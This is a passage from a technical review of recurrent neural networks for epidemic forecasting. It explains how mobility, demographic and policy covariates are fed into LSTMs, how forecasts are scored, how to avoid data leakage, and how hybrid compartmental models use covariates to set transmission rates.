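# Recurrent neural networks with covariates in epidemic forecasting: do mobility, sociodemographic and policy data improve accuracy?

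## Epidemic forecasts, covariates and recurrent neural networks

Epidemic forecasts predict how many people will catch an infectious disease, enter hospital with it or die of it, usually one to four weeks ahead. Hospitals and health agencies use them to plan staff, beds and vaccination. Since about 2017, some forecasters have used recurrent neural networks, which process a series of past counts one step at a time. Many also give the network covariates, which are inputs other than the past values of the series being forecast, such as how much people move about, who lives in a place and which restrictions are in force.

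Past case counts already reflect how people behaved. If half a city stops commuting in early March, fewer people infect each other, which lowers the counts in late March. A mobility, demographic or policy series might still improve a forecast by showing a change before the counts do, or by making up for counts that are noisy or sparse. It might also give the network more weights to fit without adding useful information.

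### What goes in and what comes out

Write $y_{p,t}$ for the incidence in place $p$ at time $t$: the number of new cases, admissions or deaths in that day or week, often per 100,000 people. At time $t$ the forecaster has the last $L$ values and wants the next $H$, where $H$ is the horizon. A model with weights $\theta$ maps one to the other:

$$\hat y_{p,\,t+1:t+H} = f_\theta\big(y_{p,\,t-L+1:t},\; x_{p,\,t-L+1:t},\; s_p,\; a_{p,\,t+1:t+H}\big)$$

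The last three arguments are covariates. Those in $x$ change over time, those in $s$ stay fixed for a place, and those in $a$ have future values that the forecaster already knows.

Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, forecast daily COVID-19 admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. For each state, their network takes three daily series: reported cases, hospital admissions, and an average of admission rates in other states, weighted by how many Facebook friendships link the two populations. Reported cases and the weighted average are covariates, since the model forecasts only the state's own admissions. One branch of the network processes the last 7 days and a second branch the last 28. The network outputs 23 quantiles for each of the next 28 days. A quantile at level 0.9 is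 a value that the true count should stay below nine times in ten.

Measured accuracy also depends on the forecast target. Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022) note in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* that several early COVID-19 papers forecast cumulative totals, and that official evaluations later preferred incidence. Forecasting cumulative totals makes a model look better than it is, because most of next week's total has already been counted.

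### Three families of covariates

Mobility data come mostly from phones. Nikparvar, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-temporal prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic in US counties*, used weekly visits to shops and other places in each county, which the company SafeGraph estimated from about 18 million devices, or 5–6% of the US population. Such a series measures a mobility level, the amount of movement within one area, whereas a mobility flow counts trips from one area to another. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that phone data can over-represent younger people and that coverage can vary with income, race and education.

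Population density is a typical sociodemographic covariate. Nikparvar and colleagues also tried others, including age, race, family size, income, housing and health insurance. Modellers routinely use such data to divide a simulated population into groups, but Rodríguez and colleagues found that statistical forecasting models rarely use them.

Policy data usually come from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which records school and workplace closures, travel restrictions and similar measures by country and date. Its stringency index rates the strictness of these restrictions from 0 to 100. The index is based on the official rules, and how closely people follow them varies from place to place.

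These variables also differ in when a forecaster can know them. Density is static, so it can help a network tell one county from another but cannot on its own show that a wave is about to turn. Visits change over time, and the forecaster has data on them only up to today at best. Public holidays and school terms are known in advance, but policy only sometimes is, since a government may announce a reopening date weeks ahead and impose an emergency closure overnight. A researcher who tests a model on old data can easily introduce leakage, the use of information that nobody would have had at the time, by giving the model the mobility or policy values of the weeks it forecasts. Nikparvar and colleagues avoided this by having their network forecast visits along with cases and deaths.

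### Why behaviour matters to the next four weeks

A compartmental model shows where behaviour enters an epidemic. It moves people between groups at set rates. In the simplest version there are $S$ susceptible people, $I$ infected people and a third group who have recovered, in a population of $N$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I$$

The rate $\beta$ combines how often people meet with how easily the virus passes between them, and $\gamma$ is the rate of recovery. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects at a given time. In this model it equals $R_t = \beta S / (\gamma N)$, and at the start of an epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, it is simply $\beta/\gamma$. Substituting it into the second equation gives

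$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \gamma I\,(R_t - 1)$$

so infections grow when $R_t$ is above 1 and shrink when it is below.

Small differences in $R_t$ compound quickly. If people stay infectious for five days on average ($\gamma = 0.2$ per day), the number of infected people triples when $R_t$ holds at 1.2 for four weeks and falls by about 43% when it holds at 0.9. If a drop in contacts this week lowered $R_t$ from 1.2 to 0.9, hospital admissions would not show it yet, because people must first become infected, then develop symptoms, then grow ill enough to need a bed. The last step alone took about five days on average early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to figures collected by Wang and colleagues. Mobility data, unlike population density, could reveal the drop in the meantime if they track the contacts that matter.

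### Recurrent networks, step by step

A recurrent neural network needs no equation for transmission. It learns a rule from examples. Let $u_t$ be the vector of everything the network receives at time $t$, for instance this week's cases and this week's visits. The network carries a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the series so far, and updates it at every step:

$$h_t = \tanh(W u_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

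The matrix $W$ weights the new input, $V$ weights the previous state, $b$ is a constant, and $\tanh$ keeps each result between −1 and 1. After the last observed week, a final layer turns the state into a forecast, $\hat y = Q h_t + q$. The network uses the same $W$ and $V$ at every step, so the number of weights does not grow with the length of the series. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast error on past data.

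Simple networks of this kind are hard to train. To learn that an event 28 days ago matters, the training procedure must pass an error signal back through 28 updates, each of which multiplies the signal by some factor. If that factor is 0.8, about 0.2% of the signal remains at the end, and if the factors are above 1, the signal can explode.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gets round this with a second store, the cell $c_t$, which changes mainly by addition. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard equations. Without the optional links from the cell to the gates, they are:

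$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z u_t + V_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{candidate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i u_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f u_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t && \text{cell}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o u_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}$$

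The function $\sigma$ returns a value between 0 and 1, so each gate is a list of fractions, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result reaches the hidden state. With a forget gate of 0.99 at every daily step, the cell keeps about three quarters of its contents after 28 days. The original LSTM had no forget gate, and later researchers added one so that the network could reset itself. Greff and colleagues compared eight LSTM variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found the forget gate to be one of the two most critical parts.

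A covariate in $u_t$ feeds the candidate and all three gates. In principle, a fall in visits could lower the forget gate so that the network retains less of the growth of earlier weeks, but only if the training data held enough such episodes to learn from. Adding a single series requires few new weights. The first layer in Wang and colleagues' network has 256 cells, so one more input adds 1,024 weights to about 266,000.

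*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has only two gates and no separate cell. The update gate sets how much of the previous state carries over, and the reset gate sets how much of that state enters the new candidate state. Greff and colleagues describe the GRU as a simplified LSTM and cite mixed results from an early comparison of the two.

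### How to score a forecast

A forecast's error is hard to interpret on its own, so it is usually compared with the error of a baseline, a reference forecast that takes no skill to make. The persistence baseline repeats the last observed value, $\hat y_{t+H} = y_t$. It is surprisingly hard to beat one week ahead, but it gets worse as the horizon $H$ grows.

For forecasts that consist of a single number, two scores dominate. Over $n$ forecasts,

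$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |y_j - \hat y_j|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \hat y_j)^2}$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) weights misses in proportion to their size, while the root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses extra weight. Four forecasts that miss by 10, 10, 10 and 50 cases have an MAE of 20 and an RMSE of about 26. On raw counts, the RMSE depends heavily on a few large places or peak weeks, so whether a covariate seems useful can depend on how it changes the errors there.

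Forecasters increasingly give ranges as well. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to score them. Take a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$. Its interval score is its width, plus a penalty if the observed value $y$ falls outside:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y-u)$$

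The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model forecasts a median of 100 admissions, with a 50% interval from 85 to 120 and an 80% interval from 70 to 150, and the hospital then admits 130 people.

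- The median misses by 30, which contributes 15.
- The 50% interval ($\alpha = 0.5$) is 35 wide and misses by 10, so its score is 35 + 4 × 10 = 75. Its weight of 0.25 makes that 18.75.
- The 80% interval ($\alpha = 0.2$) is 80 wide and contains the outcome, so its score is 80. Its weight of 0.1 makes that 8.

The sum is 41.75, which divided by 2.5 gives a WIS of 16.7. A model with the same median but narrower intervals, 95 to 105 and 90 to 110, would score 25.8. A model that gave only the number 100 would score 30, because the WIS of a single number equals its absolute error. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the US repository that collected weekly forecasts from many teams, chose a version with 11 intervals. The endpoints of those intervals and the median are the 23 quantiles in Wang and colleagues' output. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater data in disease forecasting, calls the WIS the de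 facto standard in the field.

### From 2017 to the present rivals

Recurrent networks were first used in this field to forecast influenza, and even the early studies differed in their findings on covariates. In *Forecasting influenza-like illness dynamics for military populations*, Volkova, Ayton and colleagues (2017) described their work as a pioneer study of recurrent networks for this task. They chose LSTMs because the memory cell can exploit long context and because the networks had done well on speech and translation. One LSTM branch took past illness rates near 31 military sites, and the other took word statistics from 171 million tweets. The combined model clearly beat the one with illness data alone. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the forecasts across all 31 sites were trained on two years of weekly data and tested on a single year, 2014. The model was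 also large for so little data, since 10,000 word frequencies feeding 2,048 cells imply some 82 million input weights.

Aiken, Nguyen and Santillana (2019), in *Towards the Use of Neural Networks for Influenza Prediction*, argued that the growing volume of surveillance data had made recurrent networks feasible. Their GRU had only five hidden units, and they retrained it every week on all the data available so far. It beat linear models and random forests at horizons of four and eight weeks, both for 37 states and for 159 cities. Adding Google searches for flu-related terms improved the simpler models but did not improve the GRU at any horizon. Aiken and colleagues suspected that the extra inputs gave the network more weights than the data could estimate reliably, and thought that more training data might change the result. They also used final, revised counts instead of vintage data (the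 counts available on the day of each forecast), which made the test easier than real forecasting.

Many such models then appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of nine studies on the course of the epidemic that the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19* identified, six used LSTMs. Researchers turned to these models partly because they were dissatisfied with compartmental models, which, as Nikparvar and colleagues complained, need many assumed parameters and often hold transition rates constant even though behaviour and policy change them. Some early work was rash. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods* describes an LSTM that Chimmula and Zhang trained on data up to 31 March 2020. They concluded from it that the outbreak would end by the end of June, which was true only of the first wave.

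LSTMs remain in use. In *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, Cherukuri, Bova and colleagues (2025) report that the US military's health surveillance division assessed one on the 2023–24 influenza season. But LSTMs now have strong competitors. Transformers, which compare all time steps directly instead of carrying a state forward, entered influenza forecasting with *Deep Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020). In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared 17 deep forecasting models on the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in ten US regions. They averaged the mean squared error, which is the square of the RMSE, over horizons of one to four weeks.

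| Model | Type | Later weeks, same regions | Regions absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore | mixture of several pretrained models | 0.382 | – |
| PatchTST | transformer | 0.439 | 0.449 |
| LSTM | recurrent | 0.449 | 0.609 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | LSTM with attention | 0.454 | 0.502 |
| Chronos-T5-base | pretrained on many kinds of series | 0.683 | – |
| ARIMA | classical statistics | 0.962 | – |

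The LSTM and the transformer perform about equally well in familiar regions, but the LSTM does much worse than the transformer in new ones. The LSTM in the middle column forecasts all four weeks at once. A version that forecast one week at a time and fed each result back in did better at week one (0.121 against 0.145) but worse at week four (0.829 against 0.735), as its errors accumulated.

Other alternatives to recurrent networks incorporate epidemiological equations. Physics-informed neural networks, which *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) evaluates, are trained on both the data and the equations of a compartmental model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EPI-SST*, combined a transformer with the renewal equation, in which new infections equal the reproduction number times a weighted sum of earlier infections. On COVID-19 hospital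 admissions, the combined model had an RMSE of 0.345 in standardised units, compared with 0.418 for the LSTM, 0.425 for PatchTST and 0.432 for the GRU. The differences among the last three are smaller than PatchTST's variation between training runs.

The models in these two comparisons were given only past values of the series they forecast, so their scores rank architectures but do not show whether covariates help. Jafari and colleagues point out that Chronos and similar pretrained models cannot take most covariates without special adapters. The Temporal Fusion Transformer can, and its error fell when they gave it influenza hospitalisations as a second input alongside only three years of illness data. They also note that researchers who use such models as benchmarks almost always run them without epidemiological covariates.

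## How covariates are fed into a recurrent network

A recurrent network takes in a list of numbers at every time step and applies the same equations to case counts and mobility indices, so the simplest way to add a covariate is to append it to the list. This works well for a time series such as weekly shop visits. It is less obviously suited to traits that never change, and it does not determine which covariate values the network should receive for future weeks.

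### Joining covariates to the counts

With incidence $y_{p,t}$ and time-varying covariates $x_{p,t}$, the network's input for place $p$ at time $t$ is

$$u_{p,t} = [\,y_{p,t};\; x_{p,t}\,]$$

where the semicolon means that one list follows the other. With cases, visits and the stringency index, $u_{p,t}$ has three entries.

A common variant shifts the two parts by one step. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, a forecasting method from Amazon, join the previous value of the series to the covariates of the period that the network is about to forecast:

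$$h_{p,t} = \text{LSTM}\big(h_{p,t-1},\; y_{p,t-1},\; x_{p,t}\big)$$

This works for weekdays or planned promotions, and Salinas and colleagues require every covariate to be available throughout the forecast range. With mobility data, the same shift would leak future information, so an epidemic forecaster has to pair the counts with the latest mobility values published by the day of the forecast.

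Joining two series also requires them to cover the same period. Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues (2020), in *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic*, forecast flu-like illness in the United States as COVID-19 arrived. They had many seasons of flu records, but the COVID-19 signals, such as case records and test availability, began only in January 2020. Their model, CALI-Net, therefore gives the new signals to a GRU and the flu history to a separate network, then maps both outputs into a common space before forecasting. Volkova and colleagues' flu model and some policy models also use separate branches, with an LSTM for tweets in the flu model. A graph layer can also mix in values from linked places before an LSTM processes each location, as in *Spatio-temporal stochastic graph-based learning for infectious disease forecasting* (2026).

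### What an extra input costs

An LSTM with $h$ hidden units and $d$ inputs has

$$4\,\big(h(h+d)+h\big)$$

weights. The candidate and the three gates each need $h \times d$ weights for the inputs, $h \times h$ for the previous hidden state and $h$ constants. With 64 hidden units, one input gives $4(64 \times 65 + 64) = 16{,}896$ weights and twenty inputs give $4(64 \times 84 + 64) = 21{,}760$. The nineteen covariates add 256 weights each, or 29% in total.

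Placing a layer in front of the LSTM reduces the number of weights each covariate adds even further. *AICov* (Fox, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2020), a COVID-19 forecasting system for US cities, first passes all inputs through an ordinary layer of 32 units. Each covariate then adds 32 weights, so including 33 covariates increases the network's total from 6,878 weights to 7,934.

These weight counts are large relative to the data available for one place. If a city has 300 days of records and the network uses 28 days to forecast the next 28, there are 245 training examples, and neighbouring examples share almost all their days. The 64-unit LSTM has 69 weights per example with cases alone and 89 with twenty inputs, so most of the excess weights are there even without covariates.

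The larger danger is that covariates may change at the same time. Three hundred days may include two or three waves, and if visits, school closures and the stringency index all changed in the same fortnight, no amount of training on that city's data can separate their effects. The number of weights somewhat overstates the risk of overfitting, since modellers limit it by stopping training early or by switching off random units during training (dropout). Still, *MiCA* (2026), a study of mobility in epidemic forecasting, warns that models with complex components for links between regions tend to fit chance patterns in such limited data.

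### One model for many places

The usual remedy for having few examples per place is to train a single set of weights on many places. Nikparvar and colleagues cut the 29 training weeks of each US county into three-week windows, each followed by the week to forecast. This gave 26 examples per county and about 80,000 in total, which they shuffled together. Forecasts for a county at the start of its outbreak can then draw on what the network learned from counties further along. Their two LSTM layers hold about 199,000 weights, of which foot traffic accounts for only 512. The weights therefore still outnumber the examples, and the examples are far from independent because many counties went through the same national waves.

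Pooling has a price. The same three weeks of counts may lead to different outcomes in Manhattan and in rural Montana, and a network that gets only the counts has to give both the same forecast. One solution is a place embedding, a short list of numbers $e_p$ for each place, which joins the input at every step:

$$u_{p,t} = [\,y_{p,t};\; x_{p,t};\; e_p\,]$$

Training adjusts the embedding $e_p$ along with the network's weights. CALI-Net has such embeddings for 11 regions, one of which is the whole country. It produces them with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each week, it joins the embeddings to the COVID-19 signals. Its training loss also penalises differences between the hidden states of bordering regions.

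A place's embedding can capture traits that nobody measured, such as slow reporting by the local health department. But the network can learn it only from that place's own data, so it doesn't help with places absent from training.

### Static covariates

Population density or median income can serve the same purpose in a way that also works for new places. Such covariates are useless in a model of a single place because they never vary. A pooled model can receive them in three main ways.

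**Repeating them at every step.** The static list $s_p$ simply joins the input each day or week. The input gate becomes

$$i_{p,t} = \sigma\big(W_y\, y_{p,t} + W_x\, x_{p,t} + V h_{p,t-1} + \underbrace{W_s\, s_p + b}_{\text{constant for place } p}\big)$$

and the other gates and the candidate change in the same way. Repetition therefore gives every place its own constants, calculated from its traits. A dense county could get a higher constant in the input gate and so respond more strongly to a rise in cases. Fox and colleagues repeat 33 covariates for each of 110 US cities. They also tried multiplying the covariates by the average of the case and death series, so that all inputs would vary over time. Early tests gave very similar results, and they kept the simpler version.

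**Setting the initial state.** An LSTM normally starts with its hidden state and cell at zero. Two small networks $g_h$ and $g_c$ can calculate the starting values from the static covariates instead:

$$h_{p,0} = g_h(s_p), \qquad c_{p,0} = g_c(s_p)$$

Static covariates can set the initial state of a recurrent network. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) does this with an LSTM, and *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) does it with a GRU, using the static traits of hospital patients. However, the starting values fade. With a forget gate of 0.9, about 5% of the initial cell state remains after 28 steps. The Temporal Fusion Transformer avoids this problem by supplying the static information again, both when it weighs the inputs and after the LSTM.

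**Setting a gate.** Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, model river flow, where the places are river basins and the static covariates include soil and terrain. In their Entity-Aware LSTM, the input gate depends on nothing else:

$$i_p = \sigma(W_i\, s_p + b_i), \qquad c_{p,t} = f_{p,t} \odot c_{p,t-1} + i_p \odot z_{p,t}$$

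The input gate no longer changes over time, so the cells a basin uses stay fixed. The daily weather feeds into the forget gate, the output gate and the candidate $z_{p,t}$.

Kratzert and colleagues compared this design with repetition on 531 US basins, using 27 static covariates. They measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than the average flow. The median score across basins was 0.59 without static covariates, 0.73 with repetition and 0.71 with the static gate. The small loss with the static gate may arise because the gate can no longer respond to the day's weather. But each basin gets one fixed list of 256 gate values, which makes it easy to see which basins the network treats alike.

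The increase from 0.59 to 0.73 probably overstates what an epidemic forecaster can expect. The river models' only time-varying input was weather. Without past flow, they depended on the static covariates to tell basins apart. Epidemic models can use past case counts, which already contain a good deal of information about a place.

### Values for weeks that have not happened

A forecast for the next four weeks may need covariates for those weeks. Many recurrent forecasters split the work between an encoder, which processes the past, and a decoder, which starts from the encoder's final state and continues through the forecast period. If $a_{p,t}$ holds the covariates with known future values, the decoder's updates are

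$$h_{p,t+j} = \text{LSTM}_{\text{dec}}\big(a_{p,t+j},\; h_{p,t+j-1}\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,H$$

The encoder receives all the covariates, while the decoder receives only those whose future values a forecaster could know on the day of the forecast. *Population Age Group Sensitivity for COVID-19 Infections with Deep Learning* (2023) applies the Temporal Fusion Transformer to US counties in this way. It treats the age groups' shares of the population as static, infection rates and daily vaccination coverage as known only for the past, and the day of the week as known in advance.

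Mobility and most policies do not fit the last category, so a forecaster has to assume their future values or forecast them. The most cautious assumption is that nothing changes. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), which uses a transmission model rather than a recurrent network, made four-week forecasts from 13 dates in autumn 2020 and held seven policy indicators at their latest level throughout each forecast. This avoids leakage, but the indicators do not reflect a lockdown that begins during the forecast period.

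Alternatively, the forecaster can supply a scenario, such as schools closing in week two. One baseline in *EpiWorld* (2026) has a GRU-based encoder. Its policy version appends the weekly intensity of restrictions to the encoder's input, to the state passed from encoder to decoder, and to the decoder's input at every step. The output is then a conditional forecast, and its accuracy is limited by how well the network has learned the policy's effects.

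Models that use covariates well in familiar conditions may not do so in new ones. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar et al., 2026) tested language models, pretrained forecasters and simple regressions on simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each model received the history and the future covariates. When the future repeated a past event, every model improved on a forecast of the last value, by 48–85%. When the covariates went beyond their earlier range, the improvement was between −7% and 50%. None of the simulated systems was an epidemic, but the first lockdown of 2020 also went beyond the earlier range. The simulated effects were simpler than real ones, since each covariate always pushed the outcome in one direction.

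Forecasting the covariate, as Nikparvar and colleagues do with visits, avoids such assumptions. Let $v_{p,t}$ hold the cases, deaths and visits of county $p$ in week $t$. The network forecasts all three one week ahead, and then uses its own output as input for the week after:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat v_{p,t+1} &= f_\theta\big(v_{p,t-2},\, v_{p,t-1},\, v_{p,t}\big)\\
\hat v_{p,t+2} &= f_\theta\big(v_{p,t-1},\, v_{p,t},\, \hat v_{p,t+1}\big)
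\end{aligned}$$

and so on to week four. This lets the influence run both ways, since people may stay at home because cases are rising. But the forecast visits are themselves calculated from past data, so they contain no news about the future. If a governor closes restaurants next Monday, the network will still extrapolate from the last three weeks. An error in the visits for week one also carries over into the cases for week two.

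The feedback creates a further mismatch because the network usually gets the true previous value in training but an estimate of it in forecasting. Salinas and colleagues, whose network also feeds its own output back, saw no harm from this mismatch in their data.

### Covariates that set the rates of a compartmental model

In all these designs, the network has to learn from data that mobility affects infections and not, say, the death rate of ventilated patients. In *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, Arık, Li and colleagues (2020) built that knowledge into a model from Google Cloud. Like an LSTM, the model carries a state forward step by step, and gradient-based training fits all its weights together. Unlike an LSTM's state, its state consists of ten compartments with fixed meanings, including susceptible people, exposed people, documented and undocumented infections,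 and patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators.

Covariates enter only through the rates at which people move between compartments. The number of exposed people $E$, for instance, changes each day by

$$E_{p,t} - E_{p,t-1} = \Big(\beta^{(d)}_{p,t}\, I^{(d)}_{p,t-1} + \beta^{(u)}_{p,t}\, I^{(u)}_{p,t-1}\Big)\frac{S_{p,t-1}}{N_p} - \alpha\, E_{p,t-1}$$

where $I^{(d)}$ and $I^{(u)}$ are documented and undocumented infections, the two $\beta$s are their contact rates, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious. An encoder, here a simple formula with trainable weights, calculates each rate $r$ from covariates:

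$$r_{p,t} = r_{\min} + (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\;\sigma\big(c + b_p + w^\top x^{(r)}_{p,t}\big)$$

The list $x^{(r)}_{p,t}$ holds the static covariates allowed for this rate and the past several days of the time-varying ones. The constant $c$ is the same for all places, while $b_p$ is specific to place $p$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the rate between its bounds, which are 0 and 1 for the contact rates.

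Suppose $c + b_p$ and the terms for the other covariates add up to −1, the weights on recent mobility add up to 1.5, and mobility, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The sum inside $\sigma$ then drops from 0.2 to −0.4, and the contact rate drops from 0.55 to 0.40. With this lower contact rate, the compartmental model predicts fewer infections over the following weeks.

The encoder is additive, meaning that each covariate contributes a term that doesn't depend on the other covariates. This makes the weights easy to inspect. In forecasts from two dates around the start of June 2020, mobility had a strongly positive weight on the contact rate of undocumented infections, while gathering bans, school closures and stay-at-home orders had strongly negative weights. These weights are only a rough guide because mobility fell when the restrictions began, so the model can split their combined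 effect between them in many ways. An additive encoder also can't learn interactions between covariates, such as crowding in shops mattering more in a dense city.

Arık and colleagues let a covariate influence a rate only where they thought a causal link was plausible. They used only one dataset for each type of cause, because datasets of the same type could obscure each other's effects.

| Covariate | Rates it may change |
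|---|---|
| Mobility index | contact |
| Six kinds of restriction (state model) | contact |
| Number of tests (state model) | diagnosis, hospital admission |
| Population density | contact, diagnosis, reinfection, recovery of documented cases |
| Households on food stamps | reinfection, recovery, hospital and intensive care, ventilation, death |
| Share of people over 60 | all except the rate of becoming infectious |

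The rule allows the time-varying covariates, mobility and restrictions, to change only the two contact rates, out of 17 rates in total. It hardly limits some static covariates, such as income and age, which can each influence 16 of the rates.

The place-specific constant $b_p$ creates a problem of its own. Suppose density adds $w_s s_p$ to the sum inside $\sigma$. The model could set $w_s$ to zero, add the same amount to each $b_p$, and produce identical forecasts for every state in the training data. Density would then have no role, and the model would have learned nothing that applies from one place to the next. Arık and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss:

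$$L_{\text{place}} = \lambda \sum_p b_p^2$$

This term penalises differences between places that are fitted through $b_p$ rather than the shared weights. Without it, the model relied more on the constants and its forecasts generalised less well. But the penalty can also lead the model to attribute a difference to density when it has another cause. Place embeddings in an LSTM can take over the role of static covariates in the same way, and a similar penalty could limit this.

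The model gets future covariate values from separate forecasts made with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost predicts each time-varying covariate in each place from its own past values.

Arık and colleagues also ran the model without its encoders. Over three forecast dates in May and June 2020, the encoders lowered the MAE of 14-day forecasts of state deaths from 69.2 to 32.9, from 36.8 to 23.8, and from 28.7 to 26.5. These gains cannot be attributed to mobility or policy data alone, because the encoders also take in past cases, past deaths and test results, and let the model's rates change over time. The ablation also used revised data, which makes forecasting easier than it is in real time. The model normally trains on a mix of observed values and its own forecasts. Removing that mix had a larger effect than removing the encoders, raising the error on the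 first date from 32.9 to 792.6.

Later hybrids replace the additive encoder with a neural network. In *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), neural networks estimate the rates from past observations and mobility between regions. In *Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology* (2022), a network outputs time-varying parameters for a simulation of individual people. These designs can represent interactions between covariates, but their weights are harder to interpret.

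### Scaling, lags and gaps

Raw inputs differ greatly in size, and a county may have 40 new cases, a stringency index of 65 and a population of two million. The functions $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ flatten out for large inputs. Arık and colleagues rescale every covariate to lie between 0 and 1 across all places and days. Fox and colleagues do the same after dividing totals such as hospital beds by population and taking the logarithm of population. The minimum and maximum used for rescaling should come from the training period alone. Otherwise, a peak in January would influence the scale of a forecast made the previous October.

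Counts need more care, because large places have larger random errors. If a count of $N$ typically varies by about $\sqrt N$, 100 cases could easily have been 90 or 110, and 10,000 could have been 9,900 or 10,100. Fox and colleagues take the square root of the daily counts, so that both ranges become roughly ±0.5 around the transformed count. Salinas and colleagues instead divide each series by one plus its own average and scale the forecast back up.

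The training loss can also give more weight to large places. Kratzert and colleagues divided each river basin's squared error by a measure of how much its flow varies, and the mean efficiency of the LSTM without static covariates rose from 0.24 to 0.39. The median hardly changed because the gain came from the basins where the model did worst. With epidemic data, the choice of loss can determine whether the network uses a covariate that matters mainly in small counties.

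A recurrent network needs no explicit lags if its input window is long enough to include the delay between a change in behaviour and its effect. Nikparvar and colleagues found that a three-week window worked best for forecasting cases. They suspect that forecasting deaths, which come later, would need five or six weeks. Late publication shortens the useful window. If mobility data arrive a week late, the last entry available at time $t$ is $x_{p,t-1}$, and training has to use the same delay.

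Gaps occur in both covariates and counts. Arık and colleagues fill a missing value in a time-varying covariate from neighbouring dates, normally with the last value before the gap, and a missing static covariate with the median of all places. Carrying the last value forward is safe in real time, but a week without data then looks the same as a stable week unless a further input marks the gap. Filling backwards from a later date leaks future data if the gap lies near the day of the forecast. Missing targets are easier to handle because they can be left out of the loss. Fox and colleagues do this near the end of each series, where the next 14 days are not yet available.

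Daily and weekly series must be converted to the same time step. Nikparvar and colleagues used weeks, summing daily cases and deaths from Sunday to Saturday and averaging the daily visits. This removes the dips that appear when offices close at weekends, but it reduces 300 days of data to 42 weeks. A daily model can instead repeat the latest weekly value for seven days. Weekly values must not be interpolated, because the value for a Wednesday would then depend on a number that only comes out after the weekend.

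## When an added covariate can lower forecast error, and how to test it

A covariate can lower a recurrent network's forecast error only if it contains information about future cases that past cases lack. Even then, the information may come too late to use, or estimating the extra weights may add more error than the covariate removes.

### Information that past cases lack

The economist Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, called one series a cause of another if its past improves the best possible forecast. For cases $y$, a covariate $x$ and a horizon $H$, the condition is

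$$\mathrm{E}\big[\,y_{t+H} - P(y_{\le t},\, x_{\le t})\,\big]^2 \;<\; \mathrm{E}\big[\,y_{t+H} - P(y_{\le t})\,\big]^2$$

where $P$ is the best forecast from the series in brackets. The word "cause" is misleading, since the definition concerns prediction alone. Google searches for loss of smell could meet the condition without infecting anybody.

A covariate can correlate strongly with future cases without improving a forecast that already uses current cases. Suppose this week's cases have a correlation of 0.9 with next week's, and shop visits have a correlation of −0.8 with this week's cases because people stay at home when they hear of a surge. If visits have no other link to next week's cases, their correlation with those cases is 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72. Visits alone then account for 52% of the variance in next week's cases. But a linear model with this week's cases alone accounts for 81%,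 and adding visits does not raise that figure.

A covariate can also improve a forecast when it is uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppose the number of tests has a correlation of 0.3 with this week's cases, because more testing finds more infections, and no correlation with next week's. Adding it to a model that uses this week's cases raises the explained share of variance in next week's cases from 81% to 89%, because the model can correct for the part of this week's count that came from extra testing.

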